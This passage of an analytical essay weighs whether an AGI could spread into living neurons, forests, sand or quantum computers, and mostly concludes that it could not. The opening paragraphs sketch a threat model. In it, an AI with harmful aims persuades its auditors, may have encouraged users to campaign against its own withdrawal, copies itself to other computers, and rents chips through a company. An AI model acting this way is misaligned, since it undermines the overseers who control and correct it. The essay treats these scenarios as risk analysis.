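People control most of what an AGI would need to spread, including passwords, budgets and off switches. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful aims could sway its auditors. It wouldn't have to persuade many of them, and although its effect would fade over ten months, that would be little protection because handing over a password takes only a minute. Small effects can be enough with larger audiences. An average shift of 1.9 points could decide a close election if it carried over to votes, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

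Users have already helped reverse the withdrawal of a model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but brought it back within days after many users protested, some of them grieving as if for a friend. Lopez wonders whether the model had encouraged the campaign. There is no proof that it had, and people may just have liked it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, but a delay of even a few days might be enough for an AGI that could copy itself to spread to other computers.

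An AGI could also gain influence without persuading anyone, if institutions gave it work. A company has bank accounts and can sign contracts, and its suppliers rarely ask which employee made a decision. If AI systems filled enough of the roles Bach describes, an AGI could rent chips in the company's name.

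## Living tissue and ordinary matter as computers

An AGI can send a program to a chip or a request to a person. Bach expects it to spread to cells, forests and sand too, although neither method works on them. Living tissue looks like a more promising substrate than sand, because cells already exchange signals and some of them learn.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that brain cells in a dish had learned to play a crude version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The team, led by the Australian company Cortical Labs, grew thin layers of cells on chips covered with electrodes. Some chips held about 800,000 cells from the brains of mouse embryos, and others held up to about a million human cells grown from stem cells.

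An electrode can give nearby cells a small electrical pulse or detect when they fire. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulses came faster, up to 40 a second, as the ball got closer. Software counted the firing in other parts of the dish and moved the paddle up when some areas fired more and down when others did.

The cells had no inherent tendency to follow the ball, so the team supplied feedback. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable pulses and the ball restarted in a random direction. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst at once. The team based this method on the free energy principle, the theory that Leventov applies to everything from memes to quantum systems. If the theory holds for neurons, they should change their activity to avoid input they can't predict.

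The team compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15, across 399 sessions. The average rally grew longer with both mouse and human cells. It didn't grow longer with an empty chip, with cells that received no information about the ball, or with a paddle controlled by random numbers.

Kagan and colleagues report test statistics for the improvement of 6.15 for the mouse cells and 10.44 for the human cells. If each test compared the two parts of the same sessions, the average gains were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much the change varied between sessions). Those are respectable effects, but the cells still played poorly, and the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The human cells also began worse than the controls, so part of their gain only brought them up to the controls' level. The 239 sessions with playing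 cells came from just 20 cultures, which makes the results less certain than 239 independent sessions would.

In another experiment, the team varied the feedback. Some cultures got silence instead of pulses after a hit or a miss, and for others the ball kept bouncing after the paddle missed it. Only the cultures with full feedback improved during a session. Even they showed no robust learning between sessions and seemed to start again each time. An AGI would need its medium to hold data for longer than that.

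The paper's title drew more criticism than its data. Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions", which is much weaker than the usual sense of having feelings. In a letter with 30 signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. One expert, in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, thought the work valuable but saw only simple circuit responses, "not SciFi style intelligence in a dish".

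The NESS, a sceptics' society, argued in a 2022 blog post that Pong was only a metaphor. The cells received pulses and fired, and the experimenters could have displayed this activity in hundreds of other ways. This objection resembles the argument that a stone runs every program if we label its states suitably, but it is weaker here because the team fixed the labels beforehand and the cells behaved differently when the feedback changed. The cells did process information, but the team could reward only the result, leaving the cells to find their own way of producing it. To run an AGI in the dish, someone would have to make the cells carry out the AGI's steps.

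### Neurons in server racks

In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer in which human neurons grow on a chip and stay alive for up to six months. The company advertises it as the first biological computer that customers can deploy code to. It costs about $35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*.

The company has since demonstrated the CL1 with Doom, a shooting game. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* describes the machine as running the game, but also explains that the neurons receive pulses representing a simulated environment while silicon handles the interface and control. The cells play the game but do not run its program, which works out where the walls and monsters are.

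On 6 August 2026, Cortical Labs and two partners showed guests a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school that grows the cells, presents the rack as a way to increase AI capacity with much less power. There is little evidence for this so far. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, points out that the announcement contains no energy figures. Cortical Labs estimates that one unit uses about 25 watts and the whole rack no more than a kilowatt, which is low for a server rack. But IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published benchmarks comparing the rack with ordinary servers, so we can't tell how much work it does for that power. The company's chief executive has said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which can't be true of a 25-watt machine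 but might be true of the neurons alone.

Reports disagree on the number of neurons. IO+ gives about 800,000 per unit, or 16 million for the rack, whereas TechSpot and Tom's Hardware give 200,000 per unit, or 4 million for the rack. The human brain has about 86 billion. Matching that number would take 5,375 racks on the higher count. The units would cost about $3.8 billion, and the racks would draw 4 to 5 megawatts, whereas a brain uses about 20 watts. Most of the difference powers equipment that does what a body does for itself. RTVI's Russian news report *«Подлинный сдвиг»* says technicians feed the cells every three days with sugar, micronutrients and substances that control acidity, while a mixer supplies oxygen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide.

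The rack is also far too small for the example model. If each of its 16 million neurons had a thousand connections, and each connection could stand for one parameter, the rack would hold 16 billion parameters, or 1.6% of the trillion required. The harder problem is that nobody can set each connection in a culture to a chosen strength, so an AGI couldn't copy itself there. It would have to train the cells, then train a new batch when they died six months later.

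Biological neurons might need different training methods from those that developers use now. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error through all the layers to calculate how to change each parameter. Bach said in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview that this would not be stable over a hundred layers of biological neurons. He thinks nervous systems become trainable in another way, with consciousness as part of the mechanism. If he is right, an AGI whose abilities came from backpropagation might have to become a rather different kind of system to run on neurons.

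### Forests

Unlike cultured neurons, a forest can survive without technicians. It has no nerves, but Bach thinks it could still compute because other cells can also send one another messages. He describes a neuron as a cell specialised for long-distance signalling, which evolved so that animals could move their muscles quickly. He also doubts that a tree could block the signals of a fungus that had lived beside it for its whole life.

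Bach cited observations that trees and fungi communicate, for instance to warn one another of new pests. Many forest fungi live on tree roots, exchanging minerals for sugar, and their threads can join the roots of several trees into what ecologists call a common mycorrhizal network. Researchers disagree about how much these networks do.

In *Positive citation bias and overinterpreted results lead to misinformation on common mycorrhizal networks in forests* (2023), Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema, who study such fungi, reviewed the field evidence for three popular claims about the networks. They found that researchers had mapped too few networks to show that they are widespread in forests. Results on whether trees help seedlings grow by passing resources through the networks varied widely and often had other explanations, such as carbon moving through the soil. The reviewers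 found no peer-reviewed field evidence that mature trees favour their own offspring when they send resources and warnings. They also found that unsupported statements about the networks had doubled in the scientific literature over 25 years.

The review doesn't show that the networks are rare or useless. In a 2013 greenhouse experiment, Zdenka Babikova and colleagues found that warnings can travel between bean plants that share a fungus. When aphids attacked one plant, its connected neighbours began to defend themselves. But a warning like this needs only a few bits, and so does the long-distance signalling between organisms that Bach considers possible. At one bit a second, the example model's 4 trillion bits would take about 127,000 years to arrive.

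A forest would also compute slowly. Bach compared the speed of signals in the brain to the speed of sound, which is too high even for the fastest nerve fibres. Signals in plants are slower by a factor of a thousand or more. These speeds are approximate.

| Signal | Speed | Time to travel 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Wound signal in a plant | 1 millimetre a second | 8 hours |
| Electrical signal in a Venus flytrap | 10 centimetres a second | 5 minutes |
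| Fast nerve fibre | 100 metres a second | 0.3 seconds |
| Wire on a circuit board | 150,000 kilometres a second | 0.2 microseconds |

Suppose the example model had 100 layers and each layer's results had to cross 30 metres of forest before the next could start. At the speed of a wound signal, one token would take about 35 days and a 500-token answer more than 47 years. If every plant could signal as fast as a flytrap, the answer would still take almost six months. These figures assume the trees do the arithmetic instantly and without mistakes, although Bach expects biological processing to be partly random, unlike digital processing.

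The trees would have no obvious incentive to compute for an AGI. Bach said a mind has to reward its cells for computing it. In the Pong experiment, Kagan and colleagues gave the neurons feedback through electrodes. A tree's cells get their sugar from the tree, and natural selection has shaped them to keep it alive and reproducing. An AGI would have to wire up the forest, alter its genes or offer the trees something they needed, and keep doing so for decades.

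### A bucket of water

Some writers extend the claim to things that aren't alive. Watson (2023), in *Substrate-independent Computation*, gives examples such as fluids that find the shortest path through a maze and glass that recognises handwritten digits. She says a bucket of water can work as a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, and tell a one from a zero. She concludes from such cases that matter in the right configuration is enough for computation, and that we may one day compute with "raw matter itself".

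*Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003), by Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka, describes an experiment in which small electric motors made waves on the surface of a tank of water. A computer divided recordings of the spoken words "one" and "zero" into frequency bands. The strength of each band controlled a motor, so different words produced different ripples. A lamp projected the ripples onto a screen, and a camera filmed them. Software then simplified the images and passed them to perceptrons, also implemented in software, which learned to identify the word.

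The water still did something useful, which is easier to see with a simpler task called XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers 1 if the total is above a threshold t. To get XOR right, its weights w₁ and w₂ must each be above t, so that either input alone gives the answer 1, and t must be at least 0, so that two 0s give the answer 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also above t, so the perceptron wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are 1.

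Now let each input make a wave. Where the waves overlap, their heights add up, and the energy there depends on the square of the height:

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The new quantity, ab, is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A perceptron that receives a, b and ab can give them weights of 1, 1 and −2 respectively. Its total is then 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 solves XOR. The perceptrons connected to Fernando and Sojakka's tank also solved XOR, by giving weight to whichever features of the ripples helped.

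This method is called reservoir computing. The reservoir is a medium that responds to inputs in complicated ways. Engineers leave it unchanged and train only the readout, which turns the medium's response into an answer. The medium has to respond differently to different inputs, and its response has to fade so that old ripples don't obscure new ones. Because of this fading, the water holds traces of only the last few moments. Everything the system has learned is in the readout, on an ordinary computer, so an AGI that used a lake as a reservoir would lose none of its knowledge if the lake were drained.

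Brain tissue can also serve as a reservoir. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, Hongwei Cai and colleagues (2023) used an organoid, a small three-dimensional clump of brain cells grown from stem cells. They converted recordings of eight people saying Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, stimulated the organoid with them, and trained a computer to identify the speaker from the organoid's activity. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of training. The organoid itself seems to have changed with experience, which water can't do. But the computer still identified the speaker, and a phone could do the task better.

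### Plates, circuits and light

In physical neural networks, the material does more of the computing. *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues, 2022) describes three systems, one using a vibrating metal plate, one a simple electronic circuit and one a crystal that changes the colour of laser light. In each system, the input combined the data with adjustable control signals. A loudspeaker vibrated the plate with this combined input, and a microphone recorded the result, which became the input for the next round.

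Training has to find control signals that lead to the right answer. Backpropagation can't run through a metal plate, so the team used a digital model of the plate. The real plate processed the data, and a computer compared the result with the correct answer and used the digital model to estimate how to change the control signals. Using the real plate for the forward step kept the model's inaccuracies from building up. On a standard test with handwritten digits, the plate reached 87% accuracy, the circuit 93% and the laser system, which also included some digital layers, 97%, compared with over 99% for ordinary software.

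*Training of physical neural networks*, a 2025 review by Ali Momeni and colleagues, suggests that AI models a thousand times larger than today's could become practical with enough research into physical networks. But it describes the work so far as small laboratory demonstrations, and says that no alternative training method has yet matched backpropagation at scale.

A lot of equipment surrounds the medium in all these systems.

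| System | Work of the medium | Work of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons playing Pong | Adjust their firing | Run the game, deliver pulses and feedback, count firing, keep the cells alive |
| Bucket of water | Mix the inputs in ripples | Turn sound into waves, film the ripples, learn and give the answer |
| Vibrating plate | Transform the data and control signals | Store the control signals, shake the plate, record it, work out how to improve |

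An AGI could use such hybrids as accessories, like a graphics card, since a plate or a crystal may do some calculations with very little energy. But these systems don't support the idea that an AGI could leave its computers and move into the plate or crystal, because most of what such a system has learned is stored in the computer.

### The least energy a computation needs

For ordinary matter to compute on a large scale, it would need energy. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

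E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

We can derive the formula from a box containing a single gas molecule, which stands for 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half, wherever it was before. One way is to push a piston in from the right to the middle. The molecule's collisions with the piston exert an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume the molecule has left. Adding up the work done against this pressure as V halves gives kT ln 2. If the temperature stays the same, all this energy passes to the surroundings as heat. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit with a tiny glass bead that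 a laser held in one of two positions. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to the limit.

Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum needed to erase one bit of information. An AI chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 240 million times that limit at room temperature. An operation handles many bits, but even if it had to erase a hundred, the chip would use over two million times the minimum.

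The limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, so if the output is 0, we can't tell whether the inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A gate that also passes on both its inputs loses nothing. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, showed in 1973 that a computer could do every calculation without losing information. It keeps a record of each step, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which undoes the record step by step instead of erasing it.

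Reversible computing can therefore go below the Landauer limit in principle, but it takes longer and needs more memory. The backward run roughly doubles the number of steps. If each of the example model's 100 billion operations per token left one bit in the record, the record would reach 12.5 GB before the computer could clear it. The steps must also be slow, because fast changes waste energy, much as friction does. Correcting an error still uses energy, since the computer must eventually erase the information about what went wrong. Nobody has yet built a practical computer that runs below the limit.

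### A grain of sand

Bach imagined almost every grain of sand taking part in the AI's computation. A grain 1 mm across has a cross-section of about 0.8 square millimetres. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so the grain receives about 0.8 milliwatts.

Dividing that power by the Landauer limit gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ bit erasures a second. If each operation erased a hundred bits, which is a guess, the grain could do 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about three times as many as a high-end AI chip. At the efficiency of a modern AI chip, the same sunlight would power only about 10⁹ operations a second, and the example model would take about 14 hours to write a 500-token answer. With a solar cell that turned a fifth of the light into electricity, the answer would take about 70 hours of full sunlight.

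Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives a far higher ceiling. Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, used quantum mechanics to show that a system with energy E can perform at most

N = 2E / πħ

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. An operation here is a change from one state to another that a measurement could tell apart from it with certainty. The energy only has to be present and need not turn into heat. By E = mc², a 1.4-milligram grain contains about 1.3 × 10¹¹ joules, which would allow some 7 × 10⁴⁴ operations a second. But to use all that energy for computing, the grain would have to turn its whole mass into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. An equal amount of energy comes from exploding 30 tonnes of TNT. The bound is correct, but it has almost no bearing on what an AGI could do with a beach.

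The grain's size isn't an obstacle either, because it contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ atoms, or ten million for each of the example model's 4 trillion bits.

A natural grain of sand, though, performs zero operations a second. It has no logic gates and no way to load or store a program. It absorbs sunlight and releases the energy as heat. Its atoms constantly change state, which makes it a computer in Bach's loose sense, but none of those changes carries out a step of the AGI's program. The figures of 10⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁷ are limits for a device that someone might build from the same material.

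Such devices would also have to get rid of their heat. A single grain can do this easily because its surface is large relative to its volume. In a solid block, power grows with volume, but heat escapes only through the surface. A cubic metre packed with a billion 1 mm cubes, each using 0.8 milliwatts, would produce 800 kilowatts. Each square metre of its surface would have to shed about 130 kilowatts, more than a hundred times the power of full sunlight. The grains inside would also get no light, so they would need wires to supply power. Cooling the block would lower the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature, but on a warm planet the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as this saved.

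The grains would avoid both problems if they were spread out in a single layer. But a square metre of them would receive only 1,000 watts, slightly more than one AI chip needs. An AGI could get about the same result by connecting a solar panel to ordinary chips, without rebuilding a million grains separately.

### Using matter and rebuilding it

An AGI could use a medium as it is, the way Fernando and Sojakka used water. The medium would then do whatever computation its natural behaviour is good for, and the AGI itself would stay on its computers. Or the AGI could convert the medium into a computer, as chipmakers do with quartz sand. One large AI chip contains about 1.5 grams of silicon, as much as roughly 2,000 of our grains. After the conversion, the AGI would be running on a chip, with the same advantages and problems as any other digital computer.

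To compute with sand, an AGI would first have to turn it into chips, which takes mines, furnaces and factories. The claim about ordinary matter is therefore mostly a prediction about manufacturing. Bach's description of an AGI that "virtualizes itself" into an environment obscures this, because it sounds as though the environment could already compute and the AGI had only to work out how. The prediction could come true, but covering a planet in AI-built chips is different from getting its rocks and soil to think.

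Living tissue falls between these cases, because biologists can put logic gates into living cells. Alec Nielsen and colleagues wrote software that turns a description of a circuit into DNA (*Genetic circuit design automation*, 2016). They built 60 circuits in bacteria, and 45 gave the right output for every combination of inputs. Cells have a great advantage over chips because they reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour could have almost 300 trillion descendants after a day if its food lasted, so an AGI that designed one good cell would not need a factory to produce the rest.

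These gates are slow because a cell has to build up or break down proteins to change an output. At half an hour per gate, and with only ten gates in sequence for each of 100 layers, the example model would need about three weeks per token, however many bacteria ran in parallel. The largest of Nielsen and colleagues' circuits used ten regulatory genes. Cells can also lose a circuit through mutation, and those that do tend to grow faster than those that keep it, because the circuit uses energy. The AGI would therefore have to keep replacing the colony or find a way to make the circuit benefit the bacteria.

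## Quantum systems

The particles in a grain of sand or a bacterium obey quantum mechanics, so the widest version of the claim has an AGI spread into quantum systems too. This could mean that an AGI would use the quantum computers that people build, which is realistic but would help less than people often suppose. It could also mean that an AGI would run in the quantum processes that already go on in rocks, leaves and brains, but there is almost no evidence that it could.

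### Qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit also has two states that we can call 0 and 1, such as two energy levels of a barium ion, but it can be in a combination of both, called a superposition. Physicists write this as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where the numbers a and b are amplitudes and the brackets just mark a state. Nobody can read the amplitudes off a qubit. A measurement gives either 0, with probability a², or 1, with probability b², and leaves the qubit in the state it gave. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the result is 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%, and the original amplitudes are lost either way.

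A superposition differs from a tossed coin hidden under someone's hand because amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. A common operation called the Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. A measurement at that point would give a random result. If we apply the gate again before measuring, the two routes to 1 cancel because they have opposite signs. We then get |0⟩ with certainty, whereas a second coin toss would still give a random result.

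Two qubits can also be entangled, which means they share a state that neither has on its own. In the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, measuring either qubit gives a random result, but the two results always agree, however far apart the qubits are. Entanglement can't carry a message by itself, because nobody can choose which result comes up.

A full description of n qubits can need 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could keep track of them all, so a quantum computer can compute only functions that an ordinary one can. An AGI that moved to a quantum computer might gain speed, but it would not gain a new kind of thought.

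How much a quantum computer helps depends on the problem. A measurement returns only one string of bits, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and pick the best, as popular accounts sometimes suggest. The programmer has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses, because quantum computers can simulate molecules exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. Code-breaking also benefits greatly. An AGI designing a catalyst would have good reason to use a quantum computer.

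### Keeping a qubit intact

A qubit stays in superposition only while its surroundings hold no information about its state. If a passing molecule bounces off differently depending on whether the qubit is 0 or 1, the collision acts much like a measurement, and the amplitudes can no longer cancel. This loss of quantum behaviour is called decoherence. According to Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*, qubits usually last only fractions of a second.

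Even well-controlled qubits are prone to errors. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) gives typical error rates of one in a thousand to one in a hundred per operation or round of checking, so a program with a million operations would have at least a thousand errors.

Engineers can protect an ordinary bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. They can't copy an unknown quantum state, but they can spread it over several qubits. The simplest scheme turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. Extra qubits then test whether neighbours match, without revealing whether they are 0 or 1, so the amplitudes a and b survive. If the first qubit differs from the other two, the computer flips it back. Practical codes must also correct errors in the sign of an amplitude, which takes more qubits. The protected unit is called a logical qubit, and the devices it is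 spread over are called physical qubits.

Adding physical qubits also adds things that can go wrong. It helps only if the physical error rate, p, is below a threshold, p_th. For an important family of codes, the logical error rate is then roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where d, the code's distance, measures how much protection it gives. A distance-7 code can correct any three errors at once. Each step from distance 3 to 5 to 7 divides the logical error rate by p_th/p.

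In December 2024, Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip was below the error-correction threshold. Each step up in code distance roughly halved the error rate, which reached 0.143% per round of checking at distance 7, where 101 physical qubits protected one logical qubit. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out that the chip only stored a state, and that the main result relied on software that identified the errors afterwards. A year later, the Chinese processor Zuchongzhi 3.2 also showed errors falling as the distance increased to 7 (Geo News' *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025)).

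Progress since then has been fast. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Helios, a Quantinuum machine that uses barium ions as qubits.

| Code distance | Physical qubits for one logical qubit, including those for checking | Logical error rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 73 | 0.0005% |

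Each step cut the errors about twelvefold. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high. This was another memory test with errors identified afterwards, although the team showed that some of its software was fast enough to keep up with the machine. Operations on pairs of distance-5 logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. Helios has 98 physical qubits, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, so it can hold only one distance-7 logical qubit.

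Other teams have made more logical qubits with less protection for each. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes another experiment on Helios, which protected two logical qubits with a code of 20 physical ones. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the company QuEra has reduced the ratio to about two physical qubits per logical qubit, though only for storage. IBM (2026) ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, using circuits designed so that errors could be detected, and had error rates ten times lower than those of the physical qubits. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, warn that discarding runs with errors stops working in long computations, because almost every run has one.

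The largest collection has many more qubits than any of these machines. In 2025, Hannah Manetsch and colleagues at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in one array, but had not yet entangled them to compute anything.

Troyer and colleagues think useful work starts at about 100 logical qubits with error rates near one in 10¹⁰, and that demanding problems need over 1,000 logical qubits and an error rate of one in 10¹⁵. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in 10¹² (The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026)). That is about 300 times as many physical qubits as Helios has. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved in the work, told New Scientist that it remains to be seen whether errors stay this rare in more complex operations.

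### Grover's search

Grover's algorithm seems to be the quantum speed-up most relevant to general intelligence, because so many problems involve searching. Suppose exactly one of N possibilities is right, we can recognise it when we test it, and we have no other clue where to look. An ordinary computer needs N/2 tests on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about 0.79 × √N. For a trillion possibilities, this reduces the number of tests from 500 billion to about 785,000.

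With four possibilities, the algorithm takes one round. Each possibility starts with an amplitude of 1/2, so a measurement would find the right one a quarter of the time. The test changes the sign of the right one's amplitude, giving 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. The computer then reflects each amplitude about that average, so x becomes 2 × 1/4 − x. The amplitudes of the three wrong answers become 0 and that of the right one becomes 1, so a measurement now finds it with certainty. With a larger number of possibilities, N, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with the square root of N.

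But each quantum test is very slow. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimate that quantum hardware is about 10¹³ times slower than graphics processors for the same money. Slower operations account for a factor of about 1,000, error correction for 100, and the processors' ability to do many operations in parallel for 100 million. The break-even point is then

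10¹³ × √N = N, so N = 10²⁶

With a trillion possibilities to test, the quantum computer would be ten million times slower than an ordinary chip. The two would take equally long at 10²⁶ possibilities, but an ordinary chip making 10¹⁵ tests a second would need about 3,200 years to test that many. The break-even point grows with the square of the slowdown, so the factor of 100 from error correction alone raises it 10,000-fold.

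Hoefler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a hypothetical quantum computer much better than any that exists, with 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond operations. With a square-root speed-up, it could beat one ordinary chip within two weeks only if each test took at most 68 elementary logical operations. Running the example model for a single token takes about 100 billion arithmetic operations, so an AGI could not use Grover's algorithm to search for better versions of itself, even if each test ran a candidate for only one token.

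*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) reached the same conclusion about square-root speed-ups but found better prospects for algorithms that reduce N steps to about the fourth root of N. According to *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026), later studies still find that the overhead of error correction usually cancels square-root speed-ups. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that a quantum search can keep nearly the full saving in the number of tests despite errors in the test itself, if those errors are rare enough and affect qubits locally. This removes one worry about Grover's algorithm, but each test would still be slow.

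Running the AGI itself would be a poor use of a quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues' imagined machine could do about 10,500 multiplications a second at 16-bit precision. The example model needs 50 billion multiplications per token, so each token would take about 55 days and a 500-token answer about 75 years. Less precise multiplications would be quicker, but not by enough to make this practical. Quantum algorithms can multiply matrices in fewer steps, about N² instead of N³ for N rows, but with 16,000 rows this saves at most a factor of 16,000, against a slowdown of 10¹³.

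### Getting data in and out

A quantum computer also has to load the data it works on. Hoefler and colleagues assume their machine could take in 1 billion bits a second, compared with 10 trillion for one ordinary chip. The example model's 4 × 10¹² bits would take about 67 minutes to load, whereas the chip would need 0.4 seconds. The machine's 10,000 logical qubits couldn't hold the model, so it would have to reload the 25 GB of parameters in use for every token. This would take 200 seconds per token, or almost 28 hours for a 500-token answer.

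In 1973, the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved that nobody can get more than n bits of information out of n qubits. *Port-Based State Preparation and Applications* (2024) explains intuitively that we have to choose a measurement, and this may destroy what another measurement would have told us. Describing 42 qubits can take 2⁴² amplitudes, or about 4.4 trillion, which is more than one for every bit of the model, but we could get at most 42 bits back out of them. Storing all 4 trillion bits of the model would therefore take 4 trillion logical qubits. At Quantinuum's projected 300 physical qubits for each logical one, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ physical qubits.

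An apparent exception occurs when the sender and receiver already share entangled qubits. Each qubit sent can then deliver two bits, as *Quantum Computing* (2019) notes. But the receiver has to hold the other half of each entangled pair, so two bits still take two qubits in total.

An AGI might not need to read all its parameters at once, and there is a trick for this case. One qubit can store two bits in such a way that a reader can recover either of them, though not both, with 85% reliability (*(4,1)-Quantum Random Access Coding Does Not Exist*). Ashwin Nayak proved in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* that this kind of trick saves little. To recover any one of n bits with reliability p, we need at least

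n × (1 − H(p)) qubits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.99, H(p) is about 0.08, so the example model would still need 3.7 trillion qubits, and one bit in a hundred would come out wrong.

Many proposals for quantum machine learning assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a program look up many pieces of ordinary data in superposition. *Quantum algorithms* (2023) calls it an open question whether a large QRAM will ever be practical. Jaques and Rattew (2023) argue in *QRAM* that if the memory needs active control, the control hardware could often solve the same problem just as fast if used as an ordinary parallel computer.

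*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) describes a way to build quantum access to a dataset from random samples, without QRAM. For some learning tasks, a small quantum machine could then replace an exponentially larger ordinary one. This saves memory, but the machine still has to take in the samples, and the number it needs grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm queries the data. An AGI might use this method to extract a compact summary from a huge dataset, but it could not recover its own parameters from a handful of qubits, because of Holevo's bound.

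### A mind that nobody could copy

An unknown quantum state is impossible to copy. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek proved this no-cloning theorem in 1982, and Dennis Dieks proved it independently the same year.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that whatever an operation does to |0⟩ and |1⟩ separately, it does to each part of a superposition. Given a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce

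a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are equal only if ab = 0, meaning the qubit was already either 0 or 1. A machine that can copy ordinary data therefore fails on every superposition of 0 and 1.

Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery showed in 1996 how to make imperfect copies of any qubit, each with a five-in-six chance of passing a test against the original. For a memory of 1,000 unrelated qubits copied this way, the chance that a given copy of the memory would pass on every qubit is (5/6)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁹.

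An AGI whose memories or character existed only as an unknown quantum state could still move by quantum teleportation. To teleport a qubit, the sender measures it together with one half of an entangled pair and sends the result, two ordinary bits, to whoever holds the other half. The receiver uses those bits to restore the original state. The measurement destroys the sender's version, so two copies never exist at once. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* reports that Quantinuum has teleported a logical qubit.

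Such an AGI could not make a backup or leave a copy behind when it moved, so if a transfer failed, there would be no original to try again with. It also could not double every day until it filled the world's chips, as a digital AGI might.

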